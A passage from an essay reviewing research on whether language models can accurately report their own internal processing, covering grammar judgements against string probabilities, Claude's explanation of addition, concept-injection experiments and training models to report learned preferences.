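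It is less clear whether the best current models still fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) states that even state-of-the-art language models cannot generalise compositionally, but it is summarising an earlier study, and claims about the state of the art go out of date within months. Zimmerman and colleagues chose models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3 to suit their argument, and stronger ones existed by the time they published. The failures of small networks with "jump" and "hedgehog" are weak evidence about a model trained on trillions of tokens and then fine-tuned, though the newest models may still share some of them.

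It is also unclear what counts as the model's own ability. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites several studies in which models did better on compositional tasks when prompted to write out intermediate steps. If a model gets "jump twice" right only after writing down what "twice" does, then part of the combining takes place in the text it produces, where anyone can read it. The written steps may still leave out much of what produces the answer, so they can't be assumed to show how the model interprets the command.

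## What language models report about grammar and arithmetic

We can check a language model's explanation of how it handled a sentence or a sum only if we have other evidence of what it did. For grammar, we have the probabilities that the model assigns to sentences. For simple arithmetic, researchers have traced part of the calculation inside a model. Models do both tasks well, but their answers to questions about grammar and arithmetic have turned out to be a poor guide to how they do these tasks.

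### Reading probabilities instead of asking

If a language model gives "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk", and shows the same preference in many such pairs, it has learned to make the verb agree with the subject ("keys") rather than the nearer noun ("cabinet").

Hu and colleagues tested this reasoning on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, and all three of their predictions held. They predicted that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair would rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message. They expected the gap between those probabilities to tend to be larger where people also saw a larger difference between the sentences. They also predicted that probability would do badly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that were not paired.

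A metalinguistic prompt asks the model about the sentences instead. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that such a prompt tests both whether the model has some grammatical knowledge and whether it can report the result of applying it. For example, we can look up the probability of "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or we can quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and look up the probability of "are" as the answer. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probability both times.

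Hu and Levy tested six models, all versions of Flan-T5, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and found that the models' answers to questions about language did not reliably match the probabilities they assigned to words. The tasks ranged from supplying the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. With few exceptions, the models did at least as well when Hu and Levy measured these probabilities directly as when they asked questions. The answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the questions became less like next-word prediction. Some linguists had already taken models' bad answers as evidence that the models lacked grammatical knowledge, and these results show that the inference is unsafe.

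*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the same point about small models. A small model may have learned the grammar but fail at the extra task of answering questions about it. Similarly, two-year-olds can respond correctly to "Bring me the ball" but cannot reliably say whether it is a good sentence.

### Two scores for one pair of sentences

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's answers reveal anything about that model in particular. They gave each model two scores for each pair of sentences. The direct score is

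log P(S<sub>1</sub>) − log P(S<sub>2</sub>)

where P is the string probability, S<sub>1</sub> is the grammatical sentence and S<sub>2</sub> the ungrammatical one. A positive score means that the model prefers the grammatical sentence, and a larger score means a stronger preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the sentence with "are" a probability of eight in a trillion and the sentence with "is" a probability of one in a trillion. The first is eight times as probable, so the direct score is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08.

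For the other score, Song and colleagues labelled the sentences 1 and 2, asked the model which was better, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". A model may favour one label regardless of which sentence it marks, so they asked again with the sentences swapped and averaged the results. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Order in the prompt | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Preference for the sentence with "are" |
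|---|---|---|---|
| "are" first | 0.6 | 0.3 | log 0.6 − log 0.3 = 0.69 |
| "is" first | 0.5 | 0.4 | log 0.4 − log 0.5 = −0.22 |

This model leans towards the answer "1", so it picks the wrong sentence the second time. The average of the two preferences is still positive, at about 0.24, so the model's answers and probabilities agree on this pair.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They took 670 pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs that covers many rules of English, and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They wrote eight prompts, some with questions about English, such as which sentence was grammatically correct, and others with questions about the model, such as "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

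Only the questions about the model are clearly requests for a self-report. A model might give the sentence with "is" the higher probability but, because its training text included grammar books, answer that the one with "are" is correct. That answer would be true of English, but it would be false if the model had been asked which sentence it was more likely to produce. Linguists treat a person's judgement that a sentence sounds wrong as evidence of her own unstated grammar, and Song and colleagues used both kinds of question to find out whether this method works for models too.

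### Accurate answers that do not match

All the models did better than chance by both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights were more accurate when judged by their probabilities, and larger models were more accurate when they answered questions. But the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Song and colleagues found an agreement of only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

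Kappa is useful here because two accurate methods will agree on most pairs even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each method picks the right sentence 90% of the time. With unrelated mistakes, both would be right on 81% of the pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. A kappa of 0.25 means that their agreement is a quarter of the way from 82% to 100%, or 86.5%. About two-thirds of each method's mistakes would then be on pairs that the other got right, so we could learn little from a model's answers about where its own probabilities go wrong.

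### Comparing a model with its near twins

The answers might still contain a little information about the model that gave them. To test this, Song and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers correlated with its own direct scores and with those of every other model. If the answers correlated best with the model's own scores, that could be a sign of privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024) had reported such an advantage in models trained to predict their own behaviour.

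An advantage of this sort has another possible explanation. Suppose a woman's opinions about which dishes are best match what she orders in restaurants better than they match what a foreigner orders. She may have consulted her own tastes, or she may just be repeating what people say where she grew up, and growing up there also shaped her tastes. If her opinions match her twin sister's orders equally well, the match with her own orders gives us no reason to think she consulted anything private.

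Some of the 21 models were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random seed, which changed the order of the training data. Others were less closely related, such as a model before and after fine-tuning or two models of different sizes from one family. The rest were unrelated. The invented correlations below illustrate the possible outcomes.

| What a model's answers reflect | With its own scores | With a near twin's scores | With an unrelated model's scores |
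|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about grammar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge that similar models share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Information about the model itself | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The results resembled the middle row. Song and colleagues focused on 294 pairs that were hard enough for the models to disagree about. On these pairs, the correlation between a model's answers and any model's scores, including its own, never exceeded 0.25. Compared with the correlation for a model's own scores, the correlation was significantly lower for unrelated models' scores, by about 0.03, but not for those of any kind of related model. Among the OLMo models, the average correlation was about 0.13 with a model's own scores and 0.14 with the other models' scores.

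Song and colleagues also measured how similar each pair of models was by correlating their direct scores. They used that similarity to estimate how well one model's answers should fit the other's scores. A model's answers fit its own scores no better than estimated and, if anything, slightly worse.

This control may be too strict. If a model's answers came from its own probabilities, they would also fit another model's probabilities to the extent that the models were alike. Adjusting for similarity could then remove the effect the researchers were looking for. Comparing near twins has a related drawback, since their probabilities are so similar that an accurate report about one would be almost as accurate about the other.

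Less closely related models provide better evidence. Suppose a model's answers correlate 0.2 with its own scores because both partly come from the same source, and a related model's scores correlate 0.5 with those scores. If nothing else connected the answers to the related model's scores, the two should correlate only about 0.1. Song and colleagues found that the correlation did not drop significantly for related models, which suggests that the answers draw mostly on knowledge those models share.

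Nobody can run the same comparison on people, because no two people have had the same experiences in a different order. A speaker's judgement that "the librarian's easiness to please" is bad English probably fits other speakers' usage about as well as her own. The lack of a self-advantage therefore does not show that models are worse than people at reporting on their grammar, though it does show that researchers should not use a model's answers in place of its probabilities.

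Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that larger models whose weights are not public might do better. They repeated the analysis on their largest models and again found no self-advantage, but the only models with near twins were OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion weights. They also averaged the correlations over all eight prompts, which could have hidden a small advantage on the questions about the model itself.

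### Choosing a word when there is no right answer

Judging grammar might demand an unusually sophisticated kind of self-report, so Song and colleagues tried a simpler task. They gave the models the beginning of a text and two possible next words. In one item, Van Gogh surprises everyone by declaring his love to a woman and proposing either "marriage" or "fielder". A competent model will answer "marriage" and also assign it the higher probability, so agreement between the two is not evidence of self-knowledge.

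The researchers therefore also used 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 random sequences of words, where neither continuation was right, along with 1,000 items from Wikipedia and 1,000 from news articles. If a model's answers had fitted its own probabilities especially well on the nonsense, that could not have been because both fitted the truth. Again, no self-advantage appeared on any of the four sets. This is in some ways stronger evidence than the grammar experiment, because the models first learned to predict the next word, and the questions were about little more than the result of that prediction.

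Larger models judge grammar well, so their answers must still have some source. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) considers the possibility that the answers come from factual knowledge, like knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening. The probabilities would then better measure a model's competence with language. But the paper also suggests that, in models that can handle such questions, the knowledge behind the answers is just as important as the knowledge used to generate text. The two suggestions are compatible, because knowing facts about English is a real achievement, and a model can have that knowledge without being able to report on its own use of English.

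### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In arithmetic, researchers can compare a model's explanation with the calculation itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 add up to 15. The model combines these results to answer 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

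When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. One path does combine the 6 with the 9, but neither path carries a 1 or adds the tens separately. The researchers also traced the sum in the conversation that contained this explanation and found the same paths.

They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying because schools teach it, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights until they produced right answers. Training did not require the explanation to match the calculation. Claude's explanation better fits some very small transformers trained on addition, which other researchers have found do carry digits.

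The part of the model that combines 6 and 9 also becomes active when the model predicts the end time of a measurement in an astronomical table, and when it completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this part's activity with the activity for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

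One internal cause therefore contributes to many different answers. Evans looked for this kind of structure in speakers, though here it handles numbers rather than the meanings of words. The model gives a false account of this structure, so a system can have it without being able to report it.

This is a single example, and the tracing method captures only part of what happens inside the model. The question was also ambiguous. People who ask "How did you get that?" about a sum often want a method they can check, and the model's explanation, carrying the 1 to reach 95, is a good answer to that request.

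A model's accounts of its arithmetic are sometimes true. When Claude wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see that it did compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. For the cosine of 23,423, its explanation described using a calculator, which it did not have, and it seems to have guessed the answer. The two explanations might look equally convincing to a reader who could not inspect the model's internal computation.

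### Drawing the structure of a sentence

Models can nevertheless do some of a linguist's work. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, later revised to include newer models), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes asked four models about sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted another woman expelled. All four models labelled the sentence ambiguous, but only OpenAI's o1 drew a correct tree diagram of how the words group into phrases for each reading. In the first reading, "her cast" is a phrase, while in the second, "her" is the subject of "cast out".

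The other three models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Each task had thirty items, all written for the study so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the results, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

| Task | o1, correct out of 30 | The other models, correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each reading of an ambiguous sentence | 19 | At most 10 |
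| Draw a tree for a sentence with one phrase inside another of the same type | 26 | About 11 |
| Draw a tree that shows where a word or phrase has moved from | 28 | At most 8 |
| Say where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 19 | At most 4 |

In the movement task, the models had to show, for example, that "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" belongs with "arrive". Some sentences were of the same type as "the librarian is easy to please", so o1 could probably explain much of what an ordinary speaker of that sentence cannot.

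The model o1 also handled rare sentence structures. It extended "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented" to "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented", which is almost unreadable but grammatical. For each problem in the task about sounds, the model had to find a rule governing forty invented words, such as that consonants like "f" and "z" become longer between vowels. Beguš and colleagues think o1 did so well because it works through a problem in writing before it answers.

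### Analysing language and reporting one's own processing

Beguš and colleagues suggest that prompts like these might show whether a model has access to the linguistic structure behind its ordinary use of language. But a model can analyze a sentence correctly without access to how it processes that sentence. The invented languages are the clearest example. The model had never used them, so when it found a phonological rule in one, it could not have been reporting how it normally handled that language. It inferred the rule from the data, as a linguist does with a language she doesn't speak.

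The tree diagrams raise a similar problem. Beguš and colleagues told the models to follow X-bar theory, a well-established way of describing phrases, partly because it was likely to appear in the training text. Other theories of grammar would describe the same sentences differently. If a model can draw whichever diagram somebody requests, the diagrams cannot all describe what happened inside it when it read the sentence. One of them might, but we cannot tell which by checking each diagram against its theory.

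Hu and Levy make the same distinction when they say that Beguš and colleagues use "metalinguistic" in a different sense from theirs. One sense concerns judgements about language, and the other concerns a model's ability to report its own internal probabilities. A model could be excellent at judging language and still be hopeless at reporting its probabilities. As a model gets better at grammar, its answers may even become less accurate as self-reports, because they will be right about English where its own probabilities are wrong.

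Skilled analysis still matters to the view that understanding requires access to structure. A model that can explain the two readings of "Eliza wanted her cast out" could help a confused learner, and this ability seemed to be one mark of a speaker who understands more, but a grammar book could give the same help. If the access is part of the model's own understanding, its analysis should be connected to its interpretation. When it misreads a sentence, its diagram should show the same misreading, and when someone corrects the diagram, it should then interpret the sentence correctly. Beguš and colleagues graded the diagrams by themselves, so their results do not show whether this happens.

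### Reports about how meanings combine

None of these experiments tests whether a model can report how it built the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Song and colleagues tested judgements of whole sentences and choices of a single word. The addition case concerns numbers, and the tree diagrams concern grammatical structure. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* comes somewhat closer, because it compares prompts with probabilities on sentences whose meaning depends on which word the speaker emphasises. For example, "she only lent Tom the book" can imply that she lent the book to nobody else or that she lent Tom nothing else. But even there, a model reports only what a sentence means or whether it is acceptable, not how it arrived at the meaning.

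A more direct test would be to alter GPT-OSS's activations as McCoy and colleagues did, so that "polite" described the economists instead of the tourists, and then ask the model to diagram the sentence. If the diagram attached "polite" to the economists, although the text attached it to the tourists, the diagram would depend on the model's representation of the sentence and not just on its words. If the diagram followed the text while the model's other answers followed the altered activations, the model's grammatical analysis would be separate from its interpretation of the sentence.

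The models in these studies are also old. Claude 3.5 Haiku, o1 and the models that Song and colleagues used were all released in 2024, and those that Hu and Levy tested are older still. Newer models probably answer questions about grammar better, since larger models already did so in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that they report better on themselves. Outsiders would also find it difficult to repeat Song and colleagues' test on the leading commercial models, because companies often restrict access to the probabilities. OpenAI removed access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

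Some newer studies of self-report use activations instead of string probabilities. They either record the activations and ask the model to predict something about them, or alter them and ask whether it can detect the change. These methods could in principle be applied to how a model combines meanings. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns that a fact about a model's activations may be recoverable from the input alone. A correct answer would then not show that the model had access to its own states.

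## Whether any reports track a model's internal states

If no language model can report accurately on what happens inside it, models' false accounts of how they do grammar and arithmetic reflect a general limitation, not something specific to those subjects. If some models can, different training might correct these accounts. Researchers have tested this by altering a model's activations and asking whether it can detect the change, and by training it to have preferences that nobody has described to it. They disagree about the results, partly because they disagree about what introspection is.

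### How much to ask of a report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. They asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing this, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing.

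Comșa and Shanahan do accept one minimal example of introspection, which involves temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it would choose the first word about 94% of the time, and at 2 only about 67%. A model cannot look up its temperature, but it can judge whether the text it has written seems predictable or odd. Gemini, for instance, correctly inferred from the consistency of its answers that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate.

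Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. All three researchers who compared models' answers about grammar with their probabilities also worked on this paper. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must give a system more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

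To test the temperature case, they had four models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. But all these judgements were no better than chance, so they would also fail Comșa and Shanahan's requirement of accuracy. The thermometer example therefore supports the stricter definition better than the experiments do.

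In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel think that a model must also represent its state *as* one of its own states. A rule inside a model might print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Its reports could be accurate, caused by the states they describe, and hard for outsiders to match. But like a burglar alarm, the rule would contain nothing that means "this is a state of mine".

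People may not always meet this standard when they report on themselves. On one philosophical view, a woman who is asked whether she believes it is raining answers by thinking about the weather, not by inspecting her beliefs. When asked whether she understands a sentence, she may just think about what it says. Singh and colleagues criticize only the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states. To find out whether models are unable in principle to report how they use language, we can use a weaker standard and ask whether a model can give accurate reports that are caused by its internal states, without reading the answer off its own text.

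### Adding a concept to a model's activations

To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. For example, he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. If the model had only three activations, with values of (3, 1, 2) for bread and an average of (1, 1, 1) for the other words, the difference would be (2, 0, 1). He multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations during a different conversation.

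In that conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. Without this rule, an injection that made the model likely to say "love" might lead it to begin "I am thinking about", finish with "love", and be right without having detected anything before it said the word.

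Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never claimed to detect a thought. Adding the concepts also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its successes.

The failures were often strange. With "ocean" added, the model denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey made the additions too strong, they dominated the answer. For example, a model with "vegetables" added wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey didn't tell the model about the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, he could not verify most of what the model wrote, such as its claim that a thought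 felt like an intrusion.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a conversation as if the model had written it. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if he had also added the concept of bread to its activations just before the word, the model tended to accept it as intended. Its answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations, because the text was the same in both cases. People make a similar distinction when they tell a slip of the tongue from a word they meant to say.

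### Noticing that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that when a model detects that somebody has added a concept, it usually doesn't recognise which one. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its usable answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model reported an injected thought when nothing had been added, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen3 and 50 for Llama.

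When Qwen3 named a wrong concept, it was "apple" about three-quarters of the time, and both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If Qwen3 had detected concepts by recognising them, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

The researchers also found that they could change how often the models named the right concept with much less effect on detection. When the model's acknowledgement of the instructions was the concept's name instead of "Ok", naming improved more than detection. When they stopped adding the concept once Qwen3 began to answer, it detected the concept about as often as before, but with additions at middle and later layers it mentioned the right word much less. Many of the correct names therefore seem to have come from the continued addition of the concept during the answer, which made that word more likely, rather than from the model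 recognising the concept at the start.

Some of the apparent detection also came from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one layer and strength, Qwen3 answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts of its own more often at the same setting, and Lederman and Mahowald tentatively conclude that it has a real but limited ability to introspect.

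A signal that something is unusual could help a user of compositional symbols. It might prompt a model to reread a sentence or ask what it means, much as some of the children in Berko's study paused over a hard word. But the signal would not show that the model had attached "polite" to the wrong noun.

### Altered activations and misleading prompts

Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could answer correctly by tracking either. They therefore added trials in which they did not alter the model's activations directly, but told it in a prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an injected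 thought in these trials too.

The researchers then let the models answer "misleading prompt", "altered activations" or "nothing unusual". The models still could not reliably distinguish the first two. Llama chose "altered activations" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing unusual". The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic had the necessary access.

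These mistakes concern where an unusual state came from. A woman who feels dizzy may not know whether her medicine or standing up too fast caused it, but her report that she is dizzy is still accurate. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its states without knowing their origin. A misleading prompt presumably also changes a model's activations, through the ordinary processing of text. The result therefore counts against the claim that models recognise *interventions*, but not against the claim that their reports depend on something inside them.

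Their criticism is more damaging to another type of study. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Success seemed to require access to those activations until Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do at least as well using only the model's initial embeddings. When they used labels unrelated to what the sentences were about, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

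### Separate parts for whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. They gave three small models a list of ten labelled words and added a concept to the activations at one word or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word, or "none". They looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model could not use text it had already written to work out the answer. This table gives the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order.

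| Model | Right word, concept added | "None", nothing added | Right word, random change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 97% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 93% | 0% |

A random choice among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The models did less well with some other labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials where nothing had changed.

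For the last column, the researchers added random numbers of the same overall size as a concept. The models hardly ever located these changes, and Zou and colleagues infer that the models respond to what is added, not just to any anomaly. Lindsey had likewise found that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed random changes only when they were much larger, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. But Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best and did not select among the random changes. A model can also respond to some changes and not others without knowing what they are. Since Zou and colleagues never asked the models to name the concept, the results are compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's.

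To find the mechanism, Zou and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the components of an attention layer. A group of 32 heads, about 3% or 4% of the total, influenced whether a model reported any change. In a later layer, one or two heads influenced which word it named. The researchers tested this by copying the heads' outputs from one run into another. For example, the first group's outputs might come from a run with the concept at word 3, and the later heads' outputs from a run with the concept at word 7. On average, the model named the word from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the first group's run in 3% to 5%.

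When the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those from an unaltered run, the models reported changes much less often, even when the later heads still had information about where the change was. A model can therefore contain the information needed for a correct report and still answer "none". Zou and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence that a model registers a change before turning it into an answer. But a burglar alarm can have a similar two-part design, with one switch for the whole system and a separate light for each room, so the result does not show that the model represents its state as a state. It does show that the reports have causes inside the model, which the comparison of grammatical answers with probabilities could not show.

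All these reports concern changes that researchers made. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies models trained to report signals in their own activations. The parts of a model that detect an added anomaly also helped it report signals that arose on their own, though the overlap was only moderate. The paper leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access to their own internal states.

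### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers approached the problem from the other direction, by asking which of a model's ordinary states it could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimated how a small change to the activations at each layer would affect the words a model went on to write. For layer ℓ they calculated

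*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The fraction measures how much *h*<sub>final</sub> changes for a small change in *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts to find what a state disposes the model to say across conversations. Multiplying the model's current activations by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converting the result into scores for tokens gives a ranked list of words. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", the words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

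The researchers say that these representations make up a small part of a model's activity, but that the model can report them, call them up on request and reason with them. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but had trouble with more complex reasoning. This suggests that a model may do much of its ordinary interpretation of sentences using states it cannot put into words, as Chomsky thought people do. If so, we should expect models to be poor at reporting how they parse.

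Being ready to say "halfway" is different from being able to report that one is tracking one's progress. The method finds states that lead to certain words, so it doesn't by itself show that a model describes those states accurately. In its basic form, it also finds only concepts that a single token can express, such as "done". It would miss concepts like "adjective describing the object", which a report about how a sentence is put together would need.

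Gurnee and colleagues also found that training a model on what to say can change what it does. They taught a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Other researchers have tested whether a model that learns to do something can then describe what it does.

### Learning preferences from choices alone

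In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but point out that the model might be simulating its own response. Similarly, a woman can predict what she will order in a restaurant by imagining the menu and noticing what appeals to her, without knowing why it does.

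In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences and found that the models could report these preferences accurately. Further training in reporting made the reports more accurate, even about some decisions the models had not been trained to make. Singh and colleagues note that a model may have stored knowledge of its preferences without monitoring its decisions as it makes them.

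Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used a similar task to study what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with preferences about one kind of object. For example, Prometheus might be choosing between hotels that differ in noise, room size, guest rating, age and distance from the city centre. A random weight between −100 and 100 determines how much he likes or dislikes each feature, and he prefers the hotel with the higher score:

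score = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>) / (max<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is his weight for a feature and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the hotel's value for it. The fraction puts each feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that only two features matter, with a weight of −100 for noise and 40 for room size. A hotel at 0.2 for noise and 0.5 for size scores −20 + 20 = 0. One at 0.6 and 0.9 scores −60 + 36 = −24, so Prometheus prefers the first. Because the weights are random, another character might love noise, and common sense about hotels would be no help.

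The training data contained only pairs of options and the correct choice for each. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. They also worked out the weights that best explained its choices, and compared these with the reported weights using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

After 1,000 training steps, the choices of the version with 32 billion weights matched the hidden preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the model at 1,000 steps contained knowledge that was not yet available to it.

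Smaller versions of Qwen3 also learned to choose well, but their reports did not recover in this way. The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report the opposite of their real preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why.

The delay does not always occur. A Gemma model with 31 billion weights eventually gave accurate reports without it. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model's reports did not go through such a poor period either when the researchers let it reason in writing before answering. The researchers had also chosen the Qwen3 model's training settings partly because they led to accurate reports, so the figure of 0.83 is evidence that such a result is possible, but not that it is typical.

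### Moving the preferences to where reports can use them

A transformer's layers run in order, so information that first appears in a late layer cannot help an earlier one process the same token. Suppose a model prepares a report about hotels mostly around layer 38. A preference that has its main effect at layer 49 can still influence the choice between two hotels, but it may come too late to influence the report.

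To locate the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another. In the model that reported accurately, behaviour changed five or six layers earlier than in the model that did not. The preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers during training. They found the preferences in similarly early layers in the Gemma model, although its reports had not shown the delay.

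They then restricted where the model could store its preferences. A 40-layer version of Qwen3 had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. When they trained it again, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. This is their most convincing result because they controlled the storage location directly.

Accurate reports might still have a different cause from the choices they describe. To test this, the researchers made 32 pairs of models by teaching a new character's preferences to both the earlier and the later version of the large model. All the models chose well, but only those based on the later version reported well. The researchers estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choices and to reports. They then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means that the same parts contributed in the same proportions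 and 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in the accurate group, but layer 49 mattered most for choices in the other group.

The two groups' scores overlapped, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular model's report is causally based. Every accurate model in the comparison also came from the later version, so the difference might partly reflect some other effect of longer training. But the researchers also tested whether the shared parts affected behavior, by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many parts to recover a given share of the full effect, which shows that their reports and choices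 depended on many of the same parts.

### From preferences to sentences

These reports might fail the standard that Song and colleagues set. Atkinson and colleagues inferred each set of preferences from only sixteen choices, each a single token long, so an outsider could learn them with little effort by asking the model to choose. Reports can therefore share a cause with the behaviour they describe without giving the model any advantage over an observer. The lack of advantage matters for using self-reports in place of outside tests, but the shared cause matters more for the question of what a model can have access to.

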